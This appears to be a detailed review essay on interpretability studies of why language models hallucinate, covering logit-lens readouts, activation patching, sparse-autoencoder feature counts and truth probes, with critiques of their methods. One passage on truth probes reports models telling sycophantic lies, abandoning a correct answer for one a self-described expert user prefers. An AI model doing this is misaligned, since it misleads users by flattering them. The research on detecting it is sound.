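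The logit lens recovered the correct answer in 23–42% of failures, depending on the model. A tuned version, which learns a correction for each layer, recovered it in about 33–42%, and a trained probe did so in 27–31%. However, a probe trained on random labels still recovered it in 10–15%, so a third to a half of the trained probe's successes may not reflect real information. Only about 10–16% of failures had an answer that all three methods recovered.

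Even when a model's layers agree, we should expect it to sometimes write a wrong answer while the right one can be read inside it. "Canberra" has to stand out only from decoys such as "Lima" and "Oslo" to be read, but the model won't write it unless it outscores every other content token at the readout, including "Sydney".

### What the selection margin is made of

Because each logit is the product of the final hidden state and a token's stored vector, the selection margin can be split in two:

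margin = (w_answer − w_rival) · h̄ + (w_answer − w_rival) · (h − h̄)

Here w_answer and w_rival are the stored vectors, h is the rescaled final state for this question, and h̄ is the average of h over all 500 questions. The first term, the baseline, is the lead or deficit the correct token would have in an average context. The second, the context term, is what this question adds.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 11.2 and its rival 12.0, so the margin is −0.8. If the rival leads by 1.3 in an average context, the baseline is −1.3 and the context term is +0.5. The question moves the model towards the right answer, but not enough to overcome the rival's baseline lead.

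The baseline was negative in 67–82% of failures and averaged between −1.1 and −2.0, depending on the model. It also tended to be higher for tokens that are common in ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.50 to 0.57.

Word frequency still explains the errors poorly. A correlation of that size accounts for at most a third of the variation in the baseline. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with frequency from the final state, the model sometimes selected a different token, but rarely the right one. In five more models, all from the Qwen3 family, removing this direction fixed about 1% of failures, no better than removing a random one.

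### Raising the score of the right answer

In their main experiment, Ruscio and Thompson moved the model's final state along the stored vector for the correct first token until support for that token reached the median for the model's successful answers. This made it the top-ranked token in 83–92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in fewer than 1%.

The high rate is partly built into the test, since the researchers used the correct answer to decide which score to raise. A comparison in the Qwen3 models is more informative: raising support for the correct answer fixed 47% of failures in the smallest model and 85% in the largest, while lowering support for the competing answer to its median in successful runs fixed only 1–6%. The typical failure therefore came from weak support for the correct answer rather than unusually strong support for a competing one. A model that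 had learned the fact poorly would also show weak support, so these results do not show that the model had learned the fact well and suppressed the answer.

The edit can fail because stored vectors overlap. In the toy model from the beginning, the final state is (2, 1), Canberra's vector is (1, 0.5) and Sydney's is (1, 1). Adding Canberra's vector to the state gives (3, 1.5). This raises Canberra's logit from 2.5 to 3.75, but it raises Sydney's from 3 to 4.5, so Sydney's lead grows. In most of the failures that the edit did not fix, the original rival also stayed ahead.

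Even when the edit produced the right first token, only 31–38% of the full answers were correct. One reason is that different names can begin with the same token, as San José and San Salvador might, and the model may complete the wrong one because it writes the later tokens without help. In the Qwen3 models, the edit still made 21–37% of full answers correct, compared with 2–5% when the researchers only restricted the first step to content tokens.

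Failures with a readable correct answer were no easier to repair than those without one. Ruscio and Thompson paired each readable failure with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit fixed 75% of the failures where the answer was readable with the logit lens and 92% of the unreadable failures paired with them. The other seven models showed smaller gaps in the same direction, some of which could be due to chance.

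This odd result may arise because the edit raises every answer's logit to the same fixed target. Suppose two answers both trail by 0.8, one with logits of 11.2 against 12.0 and the other with 9.0 against 9.8. If the edit raises each answer to 11.8 and leaves the rival logits unchanged, the first answer still loses and the second wins. Readable answers started closer to the target, so the edit raised them less. The comparison therefore does not show that readability makes an error harder to fix, but it is evidence against treating a readable answer as one the model almost gave.

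### Copying from a wording that works

For each of the eight models, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 pairs of prompts that asked for the same fact in different words, where one prompt succeeded and the other failed. They then reran the failing prompt, replacing parts of the computation at its last token with the corresponding parts from the successful run. As a control, they used parts from a successful run about a different fact. The table shows how often the failing prompt then produced the right first token, as a range across the models. "Late" means the last quarter of the layers.

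| What was copied | From the same fact | From a different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Late attention and feed-forward outputs | 65–100% | 0–7% |
| Late feed-forward outputs only | 50–90% | 0–10% |
| Late attention outputs only | 24–64% | 0–36% |

The late feed-forward blocks seem to matter most. In every model, copying their outputs from the same fact worked far better than copying them from a different fact. Late attention gave a clear advantage in only two of the eight models.

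However, the missing support comes from more than one place. Copying the same number of parts chosen at random from all layers worked in 43–80% of pairs, and copying a block of middle layers worked in 39–74%. Copying the entire hidden state at the layer where the answer was most readable had no statistically significant advantage over copying it at another layer in the same range.

Part of the success is again unsurprising, because once every late output comes from a run that ended in the right answer, little is left that could change the result. The control runs usually had a different answer too, so the experiment cannot distinguish restoring the model's recall from inserting the answer. It does show that wording alone can determine whether a model builds up enough support for a fact, a clear case of disagreement between wordings. It does not show how many errors arise this way, because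 the researchers selected questions with one success and one failure.

Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the readable signal affects the final score. On 60 failures per model where the right answer was readable, they deleted the part of the middle-layer state that points towards the correct token. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits on average, while deleting a random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. The signal was therefore helping the right answer, but not enough to make the model give it. Some of the fall is automatic, because anything removed early is missing at the end unless a later layer replaces it.

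### Giving the model the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, ran a simpler experiment that needs no access to hidden states. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. They tested 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, about the same as Ruscio and Thompson's result for full answers.

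Starting with a random token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening phrase made no difference.

But the first token is also a hint. A person who has forgotten the capital of Australia may guess it from "Can". The size of the hint matters. Across questions in seven languages, the gains were 14–32 percentage points in English but only 4–16 in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

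Two further findings suggest that the hint is not the whole explanation. The models could solve most of the corrected errors on their own when they reasoned at length over several attempts. They also continued a correct opening more confidently than a wrong one that was equally likely beforehand and led to the same type of answer. But they evidently recognise a good opening more easily than they find one. When Sok and colleagues had them search over possible first characters without knowing the answer, accuracy barely improved because they preferred their own wrong openings.

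*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), a related study by much the same team, measured how much probability the right answer already had by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it. When the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave 24% to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C", but 31% to "Mos", the start of "Moscow". The correct answer had more probability in total, but greedy decoding picks the single most likely token, which was "Mos".

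In nine chat models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 16–47% of wrong answers occurred even though the model gave at least 20% of the probability to tokens that begin a correct answer. The share was highest in the largest models. Yeom and colleagues call these cases commitment failures and conclude that larger models more often go wrong on things they know.

That conclusion is too strong for most of the cases. In about 80% of them, the model chose a correct first token and then continued incorrectly, for example by writing "Adam Levine" where the answer was "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" does not mean that "Smith" was the more likely continuation. Counting only the cases with a wrong first token lowers the share to 3–10% of all errors. These cases are the clearest examples of an answer that was available but not chosen.

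The split of probability between "Saint" and "St" is also mainly a problem for small models and base models. In large chat models, nearly all of the correct answer's probability is on one token, but a single wrong token has more. When chat models made this kind of error, the wrong first token had an average probability of about 0.3 in the smallest models, 0.57 in the largest Qwen model and 0.49 in the largest Llama. In base models, the average stayed near 0.3 at every size. Post-training seems to make models put more probability on the token they choose, whether or not it is right.

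### The earlier claim that uncertainty fragments

In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Ruscio and Thompson explained hallucination differently. They claimed that models detect questions they cannot answer, but that the models' representations of uncertainty "fragment" into many separate groups and barely influence the output. "Fragment" here refers to hidden states, not to incoherent text.

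The evidence for fragmentation came from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how shapes are connected. Each hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The method links any two points within a chosen distance of each other, counts the connected groups, and repeats this as the distance grows. The number of groups is called the zeroth Betti number, or β₀. For six points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20, a linking distance of 1.5 gives three groups, 8.5 gives two, and 9.5 gives one.

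The researchers measured β₀, the number of separate groups, in hidden states near the boundary between easy factual questions and uncertain ones, such as questions with a false premise. In a LLaMA-3.2 model, β₀ rose from 1 at the first layer to 93 at layer 15 and 119 at layer 27. They argued that β₀ would stay close to 1 if the model had a single representation of "I don't know", and that the separate groups drift towards different wrong answers.

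A high count can have more ordinary causes. A hundred questions about a hundred subjects might well form a hundred groups in a model that works properly. Hidden states also grow larger and further apart in deeper layers, as the same version reported, so a fixed linking distance would produce more groups there. The count also does not show that the grouping causes any wrong answers.

To support the claim that uncertainty barely affects the output, the researchers calculated the direction from the average factual hidden state to the average uncertain one. They nudged hidden states slightly along it and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The effect was small, but their own control weakens the conclusion. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the output was about as sensitive to nudges along the uncertainty direction (5.85) as to nudges along a random one (5.98). Larger pushes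 along the uncertainty direction changed the top token in 66% of cases, compared with 43% for random pushes.

The current version, from October 2026, drops the topological analysis and studies the selection margin instead. It also reports that an earlier submission mistakenly applied the final rescaling of the hidden state twice. In the Qwen3 models, scores calculated with the double rescaling agreed with the model's actual top token at most 34% of the time, compared with at least 98% after the correction. The current version doesn't repeat the claim about fragmentation, but it also doesn't present the error as refuting it, so the claim is best treated as an untested hypothesis.

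### Does one layer fix the error?

Another proposal is that a model irreversibly commits to an answer at a layer partway through the network. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, call this the commitment layer. In one of their examples, the prompt mentions a river and a "bank", but Qwen3-0.6B answers as if the bank were a financial one.

At each layer, the method decodes the concepts that best match the hidden state and sorts them by whether they fit the intended meaning or the other one. The score is the intended meaning's share of the total match. If "river" and "water" match at 0.3 and 0.2 and "money" at 0.1, the score is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. In the example, river concepts still dominate at layer 15, but financial ones dominate at layers 23 and 27. The commitment layer is the first one after which the score stays low.

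Under this definition, an analyst can name the commitment layer only after seeing the layers that follow it, so the label cannot show that the error had become unavoidable there. Showing that would require intervening after the supposed commitment point and finding that the answer no longer changes. Bhatia and colleagues present layer-by-layer traces of individual prompts but do not report such a test.

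Their main statistical result is a correlation of −0.863 between the score and hallucination, across examples where a small cue determines the prompt's meaning. This result uses the score at the final layer, just before the readout selects between the same concepts. A strong correlation is almost inevitable there, and it doesn't show when the choice became fixed. The four models were also very small, with at most about a billion parameters each.

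Ruscio and Thompson's transfers suggest that an answer that looks settled in the middle layers can often still change in later ones, at least when an experimenter supplies the right input. Changing only the feed-forward outputs in the last quarter of the layers flipped the first token in at least half the pairs.

The model could instead commit to a wrong answer from one token to the next. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two were hallucinated. Akarlar then copied a hidden state from one kind of run into the other, just after the first token. At the layer where copying had the most effect in each direction, a state from a hallucinated run made 87.5% of correct runs wrong, but a state from a correct run corrected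 only 33.3% of hallucinated ones. Sampling again without copying a state gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time.

Akarlar concludes that hallucination is easy to trigger and hard to reverse. The evidence is thin, because each rate comes from 24 trials at whichever of the 28 layers turned out to work best. Averaged over all layers, the rescue rate was only 16%. The paper also reports three different rescue rates (33.3%, 29.2% and 12.5%) for what appears to be the same experiment at layer 20. The controls, such as copying a state from an unrelated prompt, covered only rescues, so general damage to the computation may explain some of the spoiled answers. During a rescue, the wrong first token also stayed in the text, where later tokens could still attend to it.

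## What happens inside a model when its input is noisy or contradictory?

When researchers shuffle the words of a text, a small language model's hidden states activate up to 2.7 times as many sparse autoencoder features as on ordinary text. One interpretation is that the model adds concepts that the text doesn't contain, which lead it to hallucinate. This link to hallucination is not well documented, though the rise in active features is. Researchers have also had little success linking hallucination to contradictions between the prompt and what the model learned in training.

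### Shuffled words

In *From Noise to Narrative* (2025), Suresh, Joseph and colleagues studied Pythia-160m, a 12-layer language model with 160 million parameters. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from ordinary web text. They then cut texts into chunks of 1 to 30 consecutive words, shuffled the chunks and counted the active features. The table shows the average count for some layers.

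| Layer | Ordinary text | 30-word chunks | 6-word chunks | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| 6 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 43.7 |
| 9 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 91.5 | 149.0 |
| 11 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 | 85.7 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |

Shuffling single words added 81 features at layer 9, and shuffling larger chunks added fewer. Suresh and colleagues call this increase "conceptual wandering" and locate it in the middle layers. In Pythia, however, the largest absolute increase came three quarters of the way through the model. The largest increase relative to ordinary text came at layer 11, where the feature count grew 2.7 times.

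They found a similar but much smaller effect in a vision model, where shuffling small patches of an image raised the count at layer 6 from 966 to 1,004. They also fed this model 1.3 million images of random noise, trained autoencoders on the resulting hidden states, and identified the real photographs that most activated each feature. For many features, these photographs formed a coherent group, such as sharks or bookshelves. Adding some of these features to 32 unrelated images changed the model's label for all 32 images.

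This does not show that the model represents a shark when its input is noise. Hidden states for noise and photographs lie in the same space, so they are likely to vary along some of the same directions. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would show how surprising the result is.

### More concepts or a poor fit?

The number of active features depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Suppose an autoencoder's dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can represent the hidden state (3, 4) with one feature, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The state (4, 3) has the same length but needs two features, because no single direction matches it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text learns directions that suit that text, so it may need more of them to represent shuffled text, even if the model is not using more concepts.

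This kind of mismatch can raise the number of active features even when the input isn't noisy. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B and applied it to the chat version. It worked almost as well as one trained on the chat version but activated more features.

Suresh and colleagues report how well their autoencoders reconstruct hidden states only for ordinary inputs, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. One test would be to train a new autoencoder on shuffled text and see whether the count stays high.

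A later paper by much the same team uses the count mainly as a sign of distribution shift. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine it with the autoencoder's reconstruction error:

score = error / typical error + Σ zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature active on half the training examples adds nothing, because log 1 is 0, while one active on 1% adds 4.6 times its strength. The score can therefore flag unfamiliar input whether the extra features reflect the model's processing or the autoencoder's poor fit.

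Unfamiliar input can also make a model less accurate. The same paper reports that adding typos to 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, lowered accuracy from 67% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The number of active features in Llama rose with the number of typos, but this does not show that the extra features caused the errors, since a typo can also hide information the model needs.

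*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding context to a prompt changes which features are active more than small local edits do. A change in the active features is therefore not necessarily a bad sign.

### Predicting unfaithful summaries

To link features to hallucination, Suresh and colleagues switched to a different model and ordinary, unshuffled text. Gemma 2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, summarised 1,006 articles from Vectara's hallucination test. A separate model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated).

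For each article, the researchers recorded the highest activation that each of 16,384 features reached on any token. They then fitted a regression that predicts the hallucination score from four weighted sums of these numbers. On articles not used in the fitting, predictions from layer 11 accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.27). These predictions were also correct 73% of the time about whether a score was above or below the median, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions from layer 18 were no better than chance.

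The hidden states for an article therefore carry some information about how faithful the summary will be, before Gemma starts writing it. But this experiment does not test conceptual wandering, because the articles were not noisy and the regression used the activation of particular features, not the total number of active ones. The vision model is the only one in which Suresh and colleagues tested whether the number of active features predicts errors. It predicted wrong labels with an AUC of 0.65 on natural images and 0.61 on shuffled ones.

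The regression may also have picked up the effect of article length. A longer article gives every feature more chances to reach a high maximum, and it may be harder to summarise faithfully.

In an appendix, the researchers compare their method with others on several question sets. On TriviaQA, their method's best layer had an AUC of 0.71, against 0.69 for the best alternative, a difference smaller than the typical variation between test runs. On CoQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage, their method reached only 0.54, while a method that compares the wording of several sampled answers reached 0.66. Like the summary task, CoQA requires the model to rely on a given text, so the weak result is a reason to doubt that the method detects unfaithfulness in general.

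*HalluSAE* (2026) describes a later detector built on 100 features, and reports that individual features correspond to types of error such as shifted numbers and confused entities.

### Switching off ten features

Suresh and colleagues also tested whether suppressing features reduces hallucination. They ranked the layer-11 features by their influence on the regression, then set the top ten to zero while Gemma summarised the 252 articles whose original summaries had the highest hallucination scores. They did not change the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. The average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

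In one example, Gemma's summary of an article about a review of care for older people in Wales included an invented completion date of 2023. When the ten features were suppressed, the summary described the review without giving a date.

Some or all of the fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of cases selected for extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. Gemma's output did not involve random sampling, so running it again unchanged would have given the same summaries. But an edit that changes the wording produces a new summary, even if the edit has nothing to do with hallucination. On average, the score of the new summary would be roughly

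overall mean + r × (0.91 − overall mean)

where r is the correlation between the scores of two different summaries of the same article. If the overall mean were 0.5 and r were 0.54, the average would fall to 0.72 whichever features the researchers had suppressed.

Suresh and colleagues do not report the usual control, which is to suppress ten random features for comparison. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how useful such a control can be. Removing the 50 features that mattered most to a classifier of actions in videos lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, whereas removing 50 random features left it almost unchanged, at 19.2%.

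Suresh and colleagues also give no results for the other three quarters of the articles, where suppression may have made some summaries worse. They do not say whether they chose the ten features using different articles than they used to test suppression.

The hallucination score can also penalise vagueness. Gemma summarised an article about a boy with a rare blood cancer as a reminder to stay positive and never give up hope. The researchers complained only that the summary left out the illness and other core facts. With the features suppressed, Gemma named the boy and his illness, and the score fell by 0.74. Part of the average improvement may therefore come from more specific summaries rather than fewer inventions.

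The meaning of the ten features is also uncertain. Kissane and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the base version of the first Gemma 2B model failed on its chat version, because the two versions' weights were unusually different. Suresh and colleagues describe their autoencoders only as pre-trained Gemma 2B autoencoders. If these were trained on the base model, a regression could still find useful patterns in their output, but the features might not match recognisable concepts in the chat model.

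*Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an article by Mila, the Quebec institute where the research took place, describes the method as ready for deployment and able to "detect and eliminate hallucinations". The published evidence does not support this, since the 252 summaries still had an average score of 0.72 after suppression. There was also no random-feature control, so it is unclear whether the choice of features mattered.

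### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

A prompt can also be readable but contradict what the model learned in training. If such conflicts cause hallucinations, the two might look similar in the model's hidden states. Laraspata and colleagues tested for this similarity by training probes to detect one and applying them to the other.

The conflict probes were trained on pairs of passages, one supporting the answer the model had learned and one supporting a different answer. They were then tested on whether they could flag false answers when LLaMA-3-8B was given questions together with true or false answers. Their AUC stayed close to 0.5, the level of chance, across the layers. Accuracy dipped between layers 15 and 25, where the probes were best at detecting conflicts.

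The reverse test also failed. In Falcon-7B, a probe trained on the model's output logits had an AUC of 0.66 for hallucinations on trivia questions, but only 0.52 for conflicting passages. This second result is less informative because the probe was not very good at its original task.

The experiment is evidence against a shared internal signal, but it does not show that conflicts never cause hallucination. Other models generated the false answers, and LLaMA only processed them as input. A false answer creates a conflict only if LLaMA has learned the correct one. Processing a false statement may also affect the hidden states differently from generating one. A more direct test would put a conflicting passage in the prompt and examine the answers the model generates.

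Wei, Wang and colleagues came closer to this in *Shadows in the Attention* (2025). They asked six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters questions from TruthfulQA and added a new snippet of text to the prompt in each of 15 rounds. One series of snippets was relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors, and the other was irrelevant or misleading. In each round, the researchers compared the model's final hidden state and attention with those for the question alone.

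They report that hallucination and internal drift rose together and levelled off after five to seven rounds. Every model reached a hallucination rate of 100% when given irrelevant snippets. They conclude that the model's attention becomes "locked", after which its errors are hard to correct.

The reported figures give reason to doubt this. By round 9, at least five of the six models had the same average similarity between their answers and the reference answers, to four decimal places. Different models would be very unlikely to produce identical averages if only their own answers were scored. The scored text may have included the inserted snippets, which were the same for every model. If so, the hallucination rates are unreliable, because the detector flags any name or number missing from the reference answers, including those in the snippets.

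Drift and hallucination did not always rise together either. With irrelevant snippets, Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden-state drift fell from 0.139 in round 1 to 0.063 in round 9, while its hallucination rate rose from 90% to 100%. With relevant snippets, Llama3-8B's hallucination rate was 90% in both the first and last rounds.

The claim about locked attention rests largely on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, if they do not overlap. In this experiment it started at about 0.67 and stopped rising at 0.69 because it had almost reached its maximum. Adding snippets also makes the prompt much longer than the bare question, which forces attention to spread over new positions. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can still correct an error.

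### Errors when the facts are in the prompt

Models also make mistakes when the prompt contains all the information needed for a correct answer. The statistical account of hallucination does not predict these errors. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hallucinations arise when frequent but false associations outweigh the correct ones.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, looked for internal signs of such errors. They put 5,000 questions about films to Llama-2-7B. Each question came with up to 20 facts from a database, written as short lines such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". These always included the facts needed to answer the question.

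Their first measure is an attention score. They identified the facts that link the question's subject to the correct answer, here called the answer path. The score is the share of attention from the answer's tokens that goes to this path, minus the share that goes to the rest of the input. If 86% goes to the path and 14% to the rest, the score is 0.72, which is close to the median in this experiment.

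The second measure describes how closely the answer reflects the supplied facts. For each token of the answer, Li and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the hidden state near the end of the model and the model's representation of each relevant fact. They kept the highest similarity for each token and averaged these values over the answer.

Wrong answers had slightly more attention on the answer path and less similarity to the facts. Li and colleagues interpret the extra attention as reliance on a shortcut. But for simple questions the path is the fact that the model should use, so "shortcut" is a strange description. The correlations with error were also tiny, at about 0.05 for attention and 0.15 for similarity, so each measure alone accounts for only about 0.2% and 2%, respectively, of the variation in whether an answer was wrong.

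The pattern is more complicated when each measure is split at its median. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers in each group, including for questions that require two linked facts and questions about tables.

| Attention to answer path | Similarity to facts | One fact | Two linked facts | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5 | 36.4 | 84.1 |
| High | Low | 10.9 | 54.4 | 85.9 |
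| Low | High | 5.0 | 14.8 | 80.9 |
| Low | Low | 22.2 | 18.4 | 87.5 |

How attention relates to errors depends on the task. Among answers with low similarity, high attention to the path was associated with half as many errors on one-fact questions but three times as many on two-fact questions. On tables, the model was usually wrong whatever values the measures took.

Li and colleagues conclude that similarity to the facts is the more stable signal. The group that made the most errors always had low similarity, and the group with high similarity and low attention always made the fewest. They found the same general pattern in two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. But on two-fact questions, attention mattered more than similarity, since both low-attention groups made fewer errors than either high-attention group.

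They attribute low similarity to feed-forward blocks that fail to use the supplied facts, leaving the model to rely on what it learned in training. The measure cannot establish this because a hidden state combines the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks. They also do not report whether the wrong answers match those the model gives without the facts, which would be a simple test of whether it relied on memory.

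Li and colleagues also trained a detector on the two measures. For Llama-2-7B, it had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for attention alone and 0.63 for similarity alone. But both measures depend on the answer path, which can't be found without the correct answer, so the detector as described could not check a question whose answer is unknown. Its AUC may also partly reflect properties of the question, such as how many correct answers it has, rather than a failure inside the model.

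## Do internal signals of truth survive a change of wording, subject or language?

Internal signals of truth usually survive changes of wording, subject or language only in part. Probes trained on trivia questions still do somewhat better than chance on other factual questions, but some detectors trained on English answers fail completely on Arabic ones. Typos and odd word order also seem to weaken the signal itself, at least in the open models researchers have tested.

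### A probe that fails and a signal that fades

A probe can fail on altered input even though the hidden states still contain the information it needs. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, illustrate this with invented hidden states. In a simplified version of their example, each state has two entries:

| Claim | English hidden state | Arabic hidden state |
|---|---|---|
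| True | (2, 0) | (5, 7) |
| False | (−2, 0) | (5, 3) |

A probe trained on the English claims relies on the first entry. It gives both Arabic claims a score of 5, so it can't tell them apart. A new probe trained on Arabic claims would use the second entry and separate them. No probe could do this if the two Arabic states were identical.

Transfer matters to anyone who wants to train a detector once and use it on new kinds of questions. Separability is better evidence about the model, because a new probe can find the signal even if its location has changed.

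Probes trained to detect truth can fail on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with statements like "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 the AUC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would behave this way. New probes trained on the negated statements were almost perfect by the early to middle layers, and in the middle layers the original probes worked on both kinds of statement.

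### New subjects and new wordings

Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, perhaps because a probe learns quirks of its training data. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) designed a probe that cannot rely on such quirks. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length or style alone did not help the probe.

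They trained these probes and ordinary ones on TriviaQA, then tested both on two other question sets. One of them, PopQA, asks about many obscure subjects. The table gives the AUCs.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Added word | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Added word | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
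| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Added word | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The added-word probes transferred better in five of six cases, although the ordinary ones did better on TriviaQA itself in two of the three models. We would expect this pattern if ordinary probes partly learn the quirks of one dataset. But the two kinds of probe also use different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Even the probe that transferred best, at 0.74, would miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

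In some cases a probe clearly relies on something other than wording when it is applied to a new subject. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements comparing numbers and tested them on statements about Spanish–English translation, where they were 97% accurate. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the words of the same statements was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Two other transfers did not follow this pattern.

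More difficult statements can make true and false harder to separate, and probes trained on easier statements can transfer less well to them. Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on statements that listed two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". A new probe trained on lists of five cities had an AUC of only 0.82, so true and false statements were less separable. The probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on the five-city lists, so most of its signal did not transfer.

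A model may have a general signal of truth even if probes trained on one kind of statement fail on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes had AUCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer for one preferred by a user who claims expertise. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, including the sycophantic lies.

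Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes had missed it. The joint probe is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If the model encodes truth in the first entry of the hidden state for one kind of statement and in the second entry for another, a probe that adds the two entries can work on both without any common signal. Pushing the hidden states along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along narrower directions made it more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction.

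A probe can fail when only the wording of a question changes. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" fitted to the original questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions in that style, but only 0.52–0.59 on paraphrases. The result may not apply to ordinary models, because the fine-tuning could have tied the direction to the wording of the training questions.

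### Training new probes on altered text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested separability directly in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training new probes on each altered version of their data. They used ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. One of their four datasets, True-False, consists of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For the other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, they paired each question with a right or wrong answer.

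They altered the text in five ways:

- one to five random character edits, to imitate typos
- stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters
- negation
- the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French and Spanish

For each version, they trained a linear and a non-linear probe on the hidden state of the last token. They also used P(True), which needs no probe. They gave the model six worked examples, asked it whether a statement was correct, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies.

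To compare such different alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues used the model's average perplexity on each version. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it should be higher for text that is less like the training data. They checked this with OLMo, whose training data are public, by counting how often each six-token sequence in the statements occurred there. Across the versions of True-False, perplexity and the log of the average count had a correlation of −0.69, so perplexity is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for measuring similarity to the training data directly.

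For Llama-3.1-8B on the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods had AUCs of at least 0.96. Their AUCs fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the non-linear probe, −0.46 for the linear one and −0.64 for P(True). The non-linear probe's slope was steeper on the other datasets, reaching −1.76 on MMLU.

### What the slopes measure

Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised. A regression slope *b* normally gives the change in AUC per unit of perplexity. The usual way to standardise it is

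β = b × (standard deviation of perplexity) / (standard deviation of AUC)

Suppose three versions of a dataset have perplexities of 10, 20 and 30 and AUCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. The AUC falls by 0.01 per unit of perplexity, and the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, so β = −0.01 × 10/0.1 = −1. This is the steepest β possible, because with a single predictor β equals the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

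The MMLU slopes of −1.76 and, for Llama-3.1-70B, −5.30 must therefore be on a different scale. Haller and colleagues do not explain their scaling, but they may have taken the standard deviations from a wider pool of results. In the example, if perplexity had a standard deviation of 20 across all datasets, using that figure would change the slope from −1 to −2. In another of their analyses, the non-linear probe's slope for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU is −0.53. The negative slopes indicate that AUC falls as perplexity rises, but readers can't convert them into AUC lost or safely compare them between analyses.

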